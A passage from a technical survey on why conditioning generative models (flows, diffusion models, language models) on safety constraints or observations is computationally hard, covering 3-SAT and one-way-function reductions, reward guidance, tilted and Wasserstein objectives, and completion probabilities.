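The ratio of the first to the second is at most e^(−3M²/8 + Θ(d log m)), which is tiny if M is a large enough multiple of √(d log m). With ε = 0.3, choosing M² = (8/3)·d·(log(46m) + 1) makes the ratio at most e^(−d). For the formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses, this gives M ≈ 54.

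An efficient conditional sampler would solve 3-SAT. Given a formula, we build the network, draw one sample conditioned on y = M, and answer "yes" if the signs of x satisfy the formula and "no" otherwise. This never gives a false "yes", and when a solution exists it finds one with probability at least 1 − e^(−d). Such an algorithm would put 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in RP. Only the signs of x matter, so the sampler doesn't need unlimited numerical precision.

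The conclusion assumes that RP ≠ NP, a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Even P ≠ NP was unproved in late November 2026. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt by a team of AI agents that had not settled it, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about unpublished results. The exponential time hypothesis, as defined in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023), is the stronger conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If this also holds for randomized algorithms, any sampler that works for all these flows takes time exponential in d.

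### An example with two variables

For example, the clauses "a or b", "not a or b", and "not a or not b" are all satisfied only when a is false and b is true, which corresponds to x = (−1, 1). Each clause here has two variables, so the second layer averages two values instead of three.

At (−1, 1) all three clauses have c_j = 1, so the network outputs M·(3 − 2) = M. At (1, 1), where both variables are true, the third clause fails and the output is M·ReLU(2 − 2) = 0. At (−0.99, 1.01), just off the solution, each c_j is about 0.89 and the output is about 0.67M. The output falls to zero once the distances of the two coordinates from −1 and 1 add up to 0.06. About four in 10,000 samples from the base model land inside this peak.

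Integrating the density shows that a sample conditioned on y = M lands inside the peak 0.8% of the time at M = 3, 14% at M = 4, 90% at M = 5 and 99.9% at M = 6. At M = 6, nearly every conditioned sample solves the formula, but without conditioning, y comes within 0.01 of 6 only about once in five million draws.

With two variables we could simply try all four assignments. With 100 variables there are about 10^30.

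### Matching the observation is easy

In this flow, it is easy to produce an output with y = M. Setting x to zero and y to M gives an output that has positive density, matches the observation exactly, and corresponds to the input z = M. The same is true of any flow that can produce every possible output. Such a flow could, for example, generate a photograph whose missing pixels are filled in with static. The proof shows that it is hard to sample faithfully from the conditional distribution. In the example with 100 variables, the all-zero completion has a density more than 10^600 times lower than that of a satisfying assignment, so a faithful sampler would almost never return it.

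Feasibility, meaning whether any input produces a given target, can be hard to decide for generators that aren't invertible. Duman Keles and Hegde study this question for ReLU networks that may be unable to produce some outputs. Assuming a stronger form of the exponential time hypothesis, they prove that no algorithm can answer it in substantially fewer than 2^n steps for every network with n inputs. They also prove exponential lower bounds for deciding whether any input produces an output within a given distance of the target. For an invertible flow, the exact question is trivial because inverting the flow gives the unique input for any output.

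### Approximate samplers can be almost entirely wrong

The task remains hard even if a provider accepts a rough approximation. Lindgren and colleagues show this in a corollary for samplers that only have to come within total variation distance 1 − 1/poly(d) of the conditioned distribution, where poly(d) is any fixed polynomial in d. This requirement is extremely loose, since the distance never exceeds 1.

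Let q be the sampler's distribution, and suppose its distance from the conditioned distribution is at most 1 − γ. If the formula has a solution, the conditioned distribution gives points near solutions a total probability of at least 1 − e^(−d). By the definition of total variation distance, q can't give them less than γ − e^(−d). With d = 100 and γ = 1/d² = 0.0001, the sampler might be wrong 9,999 times in 10,000, but 30,000 draws would still find a satisfying assignment with probability 95%. (The main text of the 2020 version prints the corollary's inequality the wrong way round.)

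So if RP ≠ NP, every efficient sampler has distance greater than 1 − 1/poly(d) from the conditioned distribution on some of these flows. On those flows, it puts nearly all its probability on outputs that the conditioned distribution almost never produces.

Conditioning is hard because adding a single clause to the formula can eliminate its last solution and transform the conditioned distribution. If the formula has no solution, f_M is zero everywhere and y carries no information about x, so a sampler that ignores y and draws x from the base model is exactly right. If the formula has one solution, the same sampler is almost always wrong. A sampler that works in both cases therefore has to detect whether a solution exists. A user also can't easily tell when the sampler has failed, because a sample that doesn't satisfy the formula could mean that the sampler is bad or that the formula has no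 solution.

### Softening the condition

Lindgren and colleagues respond to the hardness result by approximating a softened target, which penalizes distance from the required value y* instead of requiring an exact match. The penalty is (y − y*)²/(2σ²), as if the observation had Gaussian noise of variance σ². The softened target can be just as hard to sample from as the original. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why.

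Let w be another draw from the standard bell curve, and write the noisy observation as

ŷ = y + σw = f_M(x) + (z + σw).

The sum z + σw follows a bell curve with variance 1 + σ². Let s = √(1 + σ²), and build the flow with sM in place of M. Because the network's output is proportional to M, dividing the noisy observation by s gives

ŷ/s = f_M(x) + z′,

where z′ is again a standard bell-curve variable. Conditioning on ŷ = sM is therefore the same as conditioning on f_M(x) + z′ = M, the original condition. The distribution of x is identical in the two problems, so both the theorem and the corollary hold for the softened condition.

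Realistic noise raises M only slightly. The σ = 0.05 that Lindgren and colleagues used for color photographs raises it by about 0.1%, and even σ = 10 raises it only tenfold.

This argument fixes the noise level and then builds a flow that is hard at that level. For a flow that already exists, enough noise makes sampling easy, because the condition has little effect and the conditioned distribution approaches the base model's own. In the two-variable example with M = 6, adding noise with σ = 1 reduces the share of samples inside the peak from 99.9% to 28%, and raising M to about 8.5 restores it.

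The proof still works when the outputs are pixels between 0 and 1, although M can't grow freely there. If we rescale y to fit this range, the noise limits the effective value of M to 1/σ. With σ = 0.05 that is 20, but the proof needs 54 for 100 variables. An observation usually includes many pixels, so we can let several outputs each carry their own noisy copy of f_M(x) and condition on all of them. The squared effective value of M grows in proportion to the number of copies, so nine are enough here. In general the number needed grows like σ²·d·log m, which is still polynomial.

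*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that posterior sampling remains hard with noisy observations for diffusion models too. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows that even a quadratic penalty on a single weighted sum of the outputs can make sampling hard, although the proof allows the penalty's coefficients to be exponentially large. In the flow calculation, the penalty stays fixed and the network provides the amplification.

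### Which flows are hard, and how rare the observation is

The proof writes the formula into the flow's weights, whereas a provider has one frozen model that wasn't built to encode a formula. A small extension, also not in the paper, moves the formula into the observation. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million possible three-variable clauses. The extended flow has one extra output for each, which is 1 if the formula includes the clause and −1 if it doesn't, and its network counts absent clauses as satisfied. Conditioning the same flow on these outputs and on y = M can then encode any formula made of these clauses, and M only has to rise to about 71. For each d, one frozen flow is enough, and the hard cases come from the choice of observation. The flow is still specially constructed, and neither version of the proof shows that a flow trained on photographs is hard to condition on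 the visible part of a photograph.

Lindgren and colleagues list many flow designs that include additive coupling layers, at least as a special case, among them RealNVP, Glow and neural spline flows. *Jet* (2024) uses affine coupling layers, which multiply z by a factor before adding to it, and a factor of 1 gives the additive layer. But its inner network is a vision transformer, so extending the proof to Jet would require showing that a transformer of reasonable size can compute what the ReLU network computes. Flows are also a minority choice for generating images. *SRC-Flow* (2026) reports that diffusion and autoregressive models have largely surpassed them, though transformer-based designs have recently revived interest in flows.

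The observation y = M is also exponentially unlikely under the base model, unlike most safety requirements. For y to come within 1 of M, either z must be enormous or every x_i must be within ε of 1 or −1. A single coordinate is that close with probability 0.29, so all of them are with probability 0.29^d, however many solutions the formula has. For d = 100 this is less than 10^(−53), and the chance of a large enough z is far smaller. Rejection sampling would therefore need more than 10^53 draws on average to get y within 1 of M, so trying all 10^30 assignments would be much faster.

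## Which conditions are hard for diffusion models, and which are not

A diffusion model learns scores at every noise level, and these make ordinary sampling fast for almost any distribution. The scores make some kinds of conditioning just as fast, but other kinds remain as hard as inverting a one-way function.

### Why the model learns scores at many noise levels

In principle, the score of the clean images is enough to sample from p. Langevin dynamics starts anywhere and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the score, adding a little random noise each time. Its position is eventually distributed according to p. But if p has two well-separated clusters, this can take exponentially long, because the sampler has to cross the empty region between them by chance. The learned score is also least reliable there, since almost no training images lie between the clusters.

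Adding noise makes the clusters overlap. At a high noise level, the images follow roughly a single bell curve, which is easy to sample from. As the noise level falls, the sampler drifts toward one cluster while the clusters still overlap, then fills in the detail.

Gupta and colleagues add noise of size σ to an image without first shrinking it. With this convention, the score of the noisy images is

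∇ log p_σ(x) = ( D_σ(x) − x ) / σ²,

where D_σ(x) is the average of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy image x, weighted by their probability. A network can learn D_σ, the denoiser, by ordinary regression on pairs of clean and noisy images. A small mean squared error at every noise level is enough for accurate samples in polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues call a distribution well-modeled if a network of polynomial size computes its scores this accurately.

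A sampler that runs in polynomial time can still need many steps. *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any sampler that relies on these scores must evaluate them at least about √d times to produce an output of d numbers. The best general methods need about d evaluations. For a color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, √d is about 1,800 and d is about three million. Practical models use few steps, which suggests that real images have more structure than the theory assumes.

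### Why the same scores don't condition the model

Suppose we have an observation y and know its likelihood p(y|x) for every clean image x. By Bayes' rule, the score of the clean conditioned distribution is

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x).

Both terms are easy to compute, so we can run Langevin dynamics on the conditioned distribution, but it can get stuck in one cluster, as before. To use diffusion instead, we need the score of the conditioned distribution after adding noise. The second term becomes the gradient of log p(y|x_σ), where p(y|x_σ) is the average of p(y|x) over the clean images that could have produced the noisy image x_σ. For a safety rule, this average is the probability that the image will be safe once denoised.

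The base model gives the average clean image but not the average likelihood. We could estimate the average likelihood by completing the noisy image many times at every step. According to *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026), this takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. Practical methods therefore use cruder estimates. Safe denoisers, which a later section covers, are one attempt to apply such estimates to safety.

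A common approach, reward guidance, completes the noisy image only a few times and moves it in the direction that raises the average of exp(r) over those completions. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this can fail badly with a yes-or-no penalty. Its base model has two equally likely clusters, one on each side of zero, and every negative output gets the same penalty c. The tilted distribution gives the unpenalized side a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−c)), which is over 99% at c = 5. Reward guidance leaves it at 50%, regardless of the size of the penalty or the number of completions, because the penalty is flat on each side of zero and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. A checker that only labels images safe or unsafe gives this kind of reward.

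Generating n guided samples and keeping the one with the highest reward raises the probability of landing on the unpenalized side to 1 − 2^(−n). This doesn't reproduce the tilted distribution either, because the result doesn't depend on c. At c = 1, the correct probability is 73%, but keeping the best of three samples gives 87.5%.

Smooth rewards cause a different error. Dandapanthula and Boffi also study a bell curve with a quadratic reward that favors outputs near a target. At a moderate reward strength, the correct tilt reduces the variance to 33% of its original value, but guidance with a single completion reduces it to 14%. They prove that the number of completions must grow exponentially to remove the error.

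Conditioning is easy, however, if the observation is a noisy copy of the whole image with equal noise on every pixel. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) points out that such an observation is already a noisy image of the kind the model handles, so we can start the usual denoising process from it at the matching noise level. Restoring a grainy photograph this way is no harder than generating a new one. Conditioning becomes difficult when the observation reveals some parts of an image precisely and little about others.

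### Hiding a one-way function in a diffusion model

Gupta and colleagues study linear measurements, y = Ax + noise. Each of the m numbers in y is a weighted sum of the values in x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. For a damaged photograph, A selects the visible pixels.

Their first idea is a model that draws a random string s of d signs, each 1 or −1, and outputs the pair (s, f(s)), where f is a one-way function. Sampling from this model is easy, but conditioning on f(s) means inverting f.

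This isn't yet a fair example, because a diffusion model might be unable to represent the distribution. At noise levels between about 1 and √d, many different pairs (s, f(s)) can contribute to the score at one noisy point, and there may be no small network that adds up their contributions. In that case, the scores themselves would be hard to compute, and we couldn't conclude from the example that conditioning is hard for a model that has them.

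Gupta and colleagues repair it by encoding the two halves differently. Each sign in s becomes a number drawn from a bell curve centered at R or −R, where R grows like log d. Each sign in f(s) becomes a number drawn from the standard bell curve and rounded to a fine grid with spacing ε. If the sign is 1, the grid points are the multiples of ε, and if it is −1, they lie halfway between those multiples. The two rounded distributions look like the same bell curve except at scales near ε, where the offset is visible.

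The scores are now easy to compute at every noise level:

- When the noise is well above ε, it blurs the grids away. What remains of each grid is a ripple on the bell curve with a relative height of about 2·e^(−2π²σ²/ε²). That is about 1.4% at σ = ε/2 and five parts in a billion at σ = ε. The coordinates are then practically independent, so the network can compute each one's score separately.
- When the noise is well below R, the signs of the first d coordinates reveal s. The network computes f(s), which is the easy direction, and this determines the grid for every remaining coordinate. Given s, the coordinates are independent again.

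Since R is much larger than ε, these two ranges overlap and cover every noise level.

A posterior sampler for this model would invert f. Suppose we have z = f(s) for an unknown random s. For each sign in z, we draw a number from the matching grid and add noise of size β, much smaller than ε. We give the sampler these numbers as its observation and take the signs s′ of the first d coordinates of its output. The noise is small enough that we can still tell which grid each number came from, so almost all the posterior probability lies on outputs with f(s′) = z.

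Gupta and colleagues prove that the procedure inverts f with probability at least one quarter, even if the sampler fails on a tenth of all observations and its output is wrong a tenth of the time on the rest. This is an average-case result, for observations that come from the model itself, whereas the 3-SAT reduction for flows would hold even if hard formulas were rare.

### How the cost grows with the number of measurements

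The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist. For any number of measurements m between d^0.01 and d/2, there is a well-modeled distribution for which posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time. The noise β in these examples is about 1/log² d, so the measurements don't have to be extremely precise. If some one-way function on m bits takes exponential time to invert, as cryptographers believe of several candidates, posterior sampling takes time at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0.

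Shallow networks are enough for the hard examples, because constant-depth circuits can compute many candidate one-way functions. The theorem also limits particle methods, which keep many partial samples in parallel and favor the promising ones. These methods converge to the conditioned distribution as the number of particles grows, but on the hard examples they need more than polynomially many.

Rejection sampling nearly matches the lower bound. With a noisy observation, it draws x from the base model and accepts it with probability

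exp( −‖Ax − y‖² / (2β²) ).

For most observations, the chance of acceptance is at least about β^m, apart from a constant factor per measurement, so the total running time is about (1/β)^m times a polynomial in d. On the hard examples this is 2^(O(m log log d)), where O means "at most a constant multiple of", so no general method can be much faster.

Under these bounds, with β = 0.05 and ignoring constants, conditioning on one measured value takes about 20 draws, while conditioning on ten takes about 10¹³. Conditioning on a few measurements of moderate precision is therefore feasible for most observations that the model itself would produce.

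Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the hard distribution is artificial. They conclude that any theory of why practical methods seem to work on real images has to assume something about the images.

### Hard conditions on a trivial model

In Bruna and Han's example, the base model outputs d independent fair coin flips, each 1 or −1, and its denoiser is exactly tanh(x_i/σ²) for each coordinate. This model is trivial, so any hardness must come from the condition.

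A linear measurement with Gaussian noise multiplies p(x) by exp(−½·xᵀQx + bᵀx), where Q = AᵀA/β² and the vector b depends on y. When x is a series of coin flips, the result is an Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each flip stands for a tiny magnet that points up or down, and Q determines how strongly each pair tends to point the same way or opposite ways. If the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q can exceed 2, no efficient algorithm can sample from the model for every Q unless NP = RP. Weaker evidence, from the limits of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, suggests that sampling becomes hard once the gap can exceed 1.

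The eigenvalues of Q measure how precisely the observation fixes x in different directions. When the observation is a noisy copy of the whole image, the eigenvalues are equal and the gap between them is zero. A large gap means the observation fixes x much more precisely in some directions than in others. Bruna and Han show that the problem remains hard when narrow bell curves replace the coin flips' exact values of 1 and −1, so the hardness doesn't depend on the flips being discrete.

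They also give an algorithm, tilted transport, that works when the gap is small. It converts the original problem into sampling noisy images under a modified quadratic condition, and then runs the ordinary denoising process to get clean ones. Let g be the eigenvalue gap. Let χ be the largest variance, in any direction, that can remain after observing a noisy copy of the whole image with noise variance 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Rearranging their condition shows that the converted problem has a single peak, and is therefore easy for Langevin dynamics, if

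χ·g < 1.

For coin flips χ = 1, so the algorithm works for every gap below the conjectured threshold of 1. The condition is much harder to meet for a damaged photograph. The missing pixels have eigenvalue zero, so the gap is 1/β², and χ has to be smaller than the noise variance β². The condition fails if the base model has two narrow clusters more than 2β apart with nothing between them, because a noisy copy at the midpoint could have come from either cluster. Sampling may still be feasible in that case, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

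### Linear rewards are easy

The February 2026 work of Moitra and colleagues on quadratic rewards asks how simple a reward can be and still make the tilted distribution hard to sample from. Their simplest case is a linear reward r(x) = v·x, such as one that favors bright images by adding up the pixel values. The tilted distribution is then proportional to p(x)·e^(v·x). With their convention for noise, in which a noisy image is √(1−σ²)·X + σ·Z, its score at noise level σ is

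v/√(1−σ²) + s_σ( x + σ²v/√(1−σ²) ),

where s_σ is the base model's score. So we can compute the tilted score exactly by evaluating the base model at a shifted point and adding a constant vector. Running the usual denoising process with this score gives samples from the tilted distribution in polynomial time.

The proof takes a few lines. Let t = √(1−σ²). The density of noisy images from the tilted distribution at x is proportional to an integral over clean images u of

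p(u)·exp( v·u − ‖x − tu‖²/(2σ²) ).

Completing the square turns the exponent into v·x/t − ‖x + σ²v/t − tu‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The integral is therefore proportional to e^(v·x/t)·p_σ(x + σ²v/t), and the gradient of its logarithm is the formula above.

We can check the formula when p is a one-dimensional standard normal. The noisy distribution is then also standard normal, so s_σ(x) = −x, and the formula gives v/t − x − σ²v/t, which simplifies to tv − x. This is the correct score, because tilting p by v moves its mean to v and adding noise multiplies the mean by t.

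A linear tilt can also move probability between distant clusters, which reward guidance failed to do. If p is equally likely to give −2 and 2, a tilt with v = 1 multiplies the odds of 2 by e⁴, or about 55. Sampling with the exact score reweights the clusters correctly however far apart they are.

### One quadratic penalty can be hard

The reward −(w·x)² decreases as a single weighted sum of the outputs moves away from zero. It has the same form as one noisy measurement. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling from the tilted distribution is intractable in general for such rewards, unless NP ⊆ BPP.

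The proof uses PARTITION, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is NP-hard. The base model again gives d independent coin flips. If the weights w are the numbers in the list, a string x of signs assigns each number to one of two groups, and w·x is the difference between their sums. The reward is

r(x) = −(d + 5)·(w·x)².

An equal split has reward 0 and so keeps its full weight. For any other split, w·x is a nonzero integer, so the tilt multiplies its weight by at most e^(−(d+5)). There are at most 2^d such splits, so their total weight is less than 1/200 of the weight of one equal split. If an equal split exists, the tilted distribution gives equal splits a probability of at least 200/201. If we round each coordinate of a sample to its sign, a sampler within Wasserstein distance 1/4 of this distribution finds an equal split more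 than 90% of the time.

For example, two sign patterns split the list 3, 2, 1 equally, with 3 on one side and 2 + 1 on the other. The other six have differences of at least 2, so the tilt multiplies their weights by e^(−32) or less.

The theorem shows hardness only when the penalty's coefficients are exponentially large, which corresponds to an unrealistically precise measurement. The coefficients come from the numbers in PARTITION, which is hard only when those numbers are exponentially large, because an algorithm can otherwise solve it by keeping a table of all reachable sums. There could still be an algorithm for the sampling problem that runs in time polynomial in the magnitude of the coefficients. Moitra and colleagues think this is unlikely but have no proof.

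Equal splits can also be extremely rare under the base model. If a penalty r(x) is zero on the safe set S and never positive elsewhere, we can sample from the tilted distribution by drawing x from the base model and accepting it with probability e^(r(x)). This takes at most 1/p(S) draws on average, so sampling under such a penalty can be hard only when safe outputs are rare.

### Convex rewards that depend on a few features

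Positive quadratics, which reward outputs for being far from zero, are easier. For a quadratic in one direction, the key identity is

e^(u²/2) = average of e^(uz), where z is a standard bell-curve variable.

With u = w·x, the left side is a quadratic tilt and each term on the right is a linear tilt, so the quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm estimates the weight of each value of z on a fine grid, draws one value according to those weights, and samples from the corresponding linear tilt. With several directions, the grid needs one dimension for each, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of directions. For positive quadratics in many directions, the problem is NP-hard even with coefficients of moderate size.

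In May 2026, Moitra and colleagues extended this to any convex reward that depends on only k features, where a feature is a weighted sum of the outputs. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so their algorithm places tangent planes at m points that cover the range of the features. It combines these planes into a smooth function G, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which lies above the reward r by at most 1 + log m. Tilting by G gives a mixture of m linear tilts, which the algorithm can sample from. It accepts each sample with probability e^(r−G), so the accepted samples follow the distribution tilted by r.

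The acceptance probability is at least 1/(e·m). The number of planes is at most (1 + 4LR)^k, where k is the number of features, L is the steepest slope of the reward, and R bounds the size of the features. At LR = 5, one feature needs up to 21 planes and two features up to 441, but ten features could need more than 10¹³. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of pixels.

Convex rewards suit a search for unusual outputs, since they are lowest in the middle and rise toward the extremes. A typical safety penalty is zero up to some threshold and grows beyond it, which makes the reward concave, a case the algorithm doesn't cover.

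Both 2026 papers assume exact scores. A trained network's errors are small on average over the noisy images that the base model usually produces, but a tilted sampler may spend most of its time on images that the base model rarely produces, where the errors could be larger. How much this matters is still unknown.

### Moving outputs instead of reweighting them

Moitra and colleagues show that the difficulty changes if we measure closeness to the base model by Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence. The goal is then to maximize the average reward minus λ times the squared Wasserstein distance from p. The solution takes each base output y and moves it to

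T(y) = the x that maximizes r(x) − λ‖x − y‖².

We can choose the best destination T(y) for each output y separately, because the total cost is the average cost of moving each output. If r is concave, finding T(y) is a standard convex optimization problem. To sample, we draw y from the base model and move it to T(y).

In their one-dimensional example, the base model is an equal mixture of two bell curves centered at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)², which is highest at x = 2, and λ is 0.15. Setting the derivative to zero gives T(y) = 1 + y/2, which is halfway between y and 2. The curve at −2 therefore moves to 0, the curve at 2 stays there, and both become half as wide.

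Reweighting with the same reward instead raises the right cluster's share from 50% to 89%. The left cluster keeps the other 11% and moves only to about −1.5. The Wasserstein solution puts 48% of outputs between −0.7 and 0.7, where the base model puts only 3%. If the two clusters were cats and dogs, many of the Wasserstein solution's outputs would be blends of the two.

For a hard safety rule, T leaves safe outputs unchanged and moves each unsafe one to the nearest safe output. If the safe set is convex, T is easy to compute. But the moved outputs end up on the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in defining the rule matters most.

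Moitra and colleagues prove that convex quadratic rewards can be NP-hard even under Wasserstein distance. If the reward depends on only a few features and has a bounded slope, a search over those features finds T(y), using computation that grows exponentially with the number of features.

| Reward | Reweighting (KL divergence) | Moving outputs (Wasserstein distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Easy | Easy |
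| Negative quadratic in one direction | Hard with exponentially large coefficients | Easy |
| Convex, depends on a few features | Easy | Easy |
| Convex quadratic in many directions | Hard | Hard |

### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Another option is to keep the conditioned distribution as the target but ask for less accuracy. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with two guarantees that, even together, are weaker than approximate posterior sampling. The guarantees require a smooth, convex penalty for violating the condition, a base model whose score doesn't change too abruptly, and exact scores.

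The algorithm applies the condition directly to noisy images. The score of the resulting target distribution is easy to compute, because it is the base model's noisy score minus the gradient of the penalty. At the highest noise level, pure noise replaces the base model, so the target has a single peak and Langevin dynamics samples from it quickly. The algorithm then gradually lowers the noise, following the target as it changes, and stops just before the noise reaches zero.

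At that point, its samples are close in KL divergence to the target for a slightly noisy base model. They are also close to the true conditioned distribution in Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the two distributions' scores. Fisher divergence mainly measures whether the samples have the right local shape. It barely depends on how much probability each of several distant clusters gets, because multiplying a cluster's probability by a constant doesn't change the score inside it.

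Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely round clusters, at (0, 0) and (λ, λ), and a noisy measurement of 0 for the second coordinate. With λ = 20 and a noise variance of 31, the true conditioned distribution gives the far cluster about 0.2% of the probability. A distribution that gives it 50% differs from the true one by a Fisher divergence of less than 10⁻¹¹. If the far cluster contained the unsafe outputs, the Fisher guarantee would barely distinguish an unsafe mass of 0.2% from one of 50%.

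The KL guarantee controls the clusters' probabilities, but only for the noisy base model. In the one-way-function example, a little noise blurs the two grids together, so the observation gives no information about s. As Parulekar and colleagues note, the noisy target is spread evenly over all possible inputs, so the algorithm returns an essentially random s. The running time is polynomial, but it grows steeply with the accuracy required. The bound on the Fisher divergence shrinks as κ^(−3/32), where κ is the factor by which the algorithm slows its progress through the noise levels, so halving the bound requires a κ about 1,600 times larger.

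### Assuming more about the images

*Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (Xun, Gupta and Price, 2025) keeps the strong guarantee and restricts the base model instead. Its first theorem assumes that p is strongly log-concave, meaning that its log-density curves downward everywhere and has a single peak. A linear measurement with Gaussian noise preserves this property, so Langevin dynamics on the conditioned distribution is fast. However, Langevin dynamics normally requires large errors in the learned score to be exponentially rare.

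Their algorithm needs only the average fourth power of the score error to be small. It draws an ordinary sample from the diffusion model and then introduces the observation gradually, first with a lot of extra noise, then with less. Each stage starts close to its target, so the algorithm never relies on the score far from the training images. If the score is accurate enough, the result is within any chosen total variation distance of the conditioned distribution, on average over observations. However, the theorem excludes any model with several separate clusters.

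*Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (2026) gives a positive result for another kind of structure, sparsity, where most entries of the signal are zero. One step of its proof describes the distribution as a weak quadratic tilt of independent coordinates, much like an Ising model with a small eigenvalue gap.

The second theorem of Xun and colleagues allows p to have a complicated overall shape, as long as it is nearly log-concave near a typical output. For example, a distribution concentrated on a thin ring is far from log-concave near the empty center, but almost every output lies on a part of the ring that looks like a smooth ridge. To handle such shapes, the algorithm needs a second observation, x₀, which is a noisy copy of the whole image accurate enough to identify the right neighborhood. It samples from the distribution conditioned on both y and x₀.

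Such an estimate makes the one-way-function example easy. In a simplified version with outputs (s, f(s)), any x₀ within distance 1/3 of the true output reveals s, and the sampler then only has to draw from a small bell curve around that output. Xun and colleagues suggest that the whole difficulty of posterior sampling may be finding the right region.

In medical imaging, older reconstruction methods can often supply the estimate x₀. Suppose that x₀ is close enough to the true image, that p is log-concave around that image, and that some algorithm, however slow, can reconstruct the image to within distance r. Then the paper's algorithm reconstructs it to within 2r in polynomial time, with a failure probability larger by at most a constant factor. This guarantees an accurate reconstruction, but not a sample from p(x|y). A general safety rule supplies no x₀, because it doesn't single out any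 particular image.

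## Conditioning a language model on a property of the whole text

A language model conditions on a prompt by continuing from it, but a safety requirement usually applies to the finished text. To condition on such a requirement, we need to know at every step how likely each partial text is to end up safe, which can be very hard to compute.

### The exact reweighting rule

The completion probability h(s) of a partial text s is the probability that the base model, continuing from s, finishes with a safe text. It equals p(S) for the empty text, and for a finished text it is 1 if the text is safe and 0 if not.

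Let v be a candidate for the next token, and write sv for s followed by v. Given that the model finishes safely from s, the probability that its next token is v is

p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s).

The numerator is the probability that the model picks v and then finishes safely, and the denominator is the probability that it finishes safely. Conditioning therefore multiplies each next-token probability by h(sv)/h(s). The new probabilities still add up to 1, because h(s) is the average of h(sv) over the model's choices of v. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) identifies this rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard way of conditioning a random process on its future.

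If we generate a whole text x this way, each step's denominator cancels the numerator of the step before, so the probability of generating x is p(x)·h(x) divided by h of the empty text. This equals p(x)·1[x∈S]/p(S), the conditioned distribution. The rule therefore produces an exact sample in a single pass, without discarding any texts.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1, and 1% of the completions of A are safe, compared with 90% of the completions of B. Then the probability that a text is safe is p(S) = 0.9·0.01 + 0.1·0.9 = 0.099, and the probability of A given S is 0.009/0.099, or about 9%. Most of the model's safe texts therefore begin with B, even though 90% of all its texts begin with A.

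### A language model built from a formula

Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that completion probabilities are hard to compute even for very simple rules. They build a language model from a formula in n true-or-false variables. The model first writes n random bits, one for the value of each variable. If this assignment satisfies the formula, the next token ends the text. Otherwise the model adds one of two filler tokens, each with probability one half, and then ends the text. Every next-token probability is quick to compute because checking an assignment against a formula is quick.

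Counting the end token, a text has n + 1 tokens if its assignment satisfies the formula and n + 2 otherwise. Each satisfying text has probability 2^(−n), and the filler token halves the probability of every other text. Finding the most probable text is therefore NP-hard, because it would reveal whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

The probability that the text is exactly n + 1 tokens long is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. Computing this probability exactly would also count the satisfying assignments, so it is #P-hard. For the two-variable formula in the section on flows, which one of the four assignments satisfies, the probability is 1/4.

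Pachet and Roy conclude that exact left-to-right sampling under a length rule requires evaluating #P-hard quantities. Showing that sampling itself is hard takes a separate argument, because some sets are easy to sample from but hard to count. In their model, any text of exactly n + 1 tokens spells out a satisfying assignment, so an efficient conditional sampler would put 3-SAT in RP, just as it would for flows. For similar reasons, no efficiently computable autoregressive model can match the conditioned distribution in general. A later section covers this theorem, which is due to Kim and colleagues.

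This proof uses a trivial rule and a complicated model, but conditioning can be just as hard when the model is trivial and the rule is complicated. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) uses a model that only flips fair coins. The rule accepts a string if the numbers it selects from a given list add up to a target. Checking a string only requires adding the selected numbers, but producing a valid string is NP-hard. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) proves that computing completion probabilities is #P-hard for context-free grammars, the kind of rules that define programming languages, even when the model picks every token independently.

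Limited access to the model can also be an obstacle. Botta and colleagues describe a model that flips coins for D − 1 bits and then adds a last bit that makes the total number of ones odd, except after one secret string, where it makes the total even. Producing an output with an even number of ones means finding the secret string by trial and error. (They state the bound as 2^(D−1) queries, but a search in random order succeeds about halfway through on average.)

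### Estimating completion probabilities

A completion probability can be #P-hard to compute exactly and still easy to estimate. For example, adding the same new variable to every clause of a formula makes the formula true whenever that variable is true, so at least half of all assignments satisfy it. The probability that a random assignment satisfies the new formula is one half plus half the original probability, so computing it exactly is still #P-hard. But 10,000 samples would estimate it to within about 0.01, and rejection sampling would need at most two draws on average.

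Estimation becomes impractical when h is tiny, because it takes 1/h trial continuations on average to see a single safe one. Nie and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. If every estimate of h is within δ of the true value, the reweighted next-token distribution is within

δ / (h̄ − δ)

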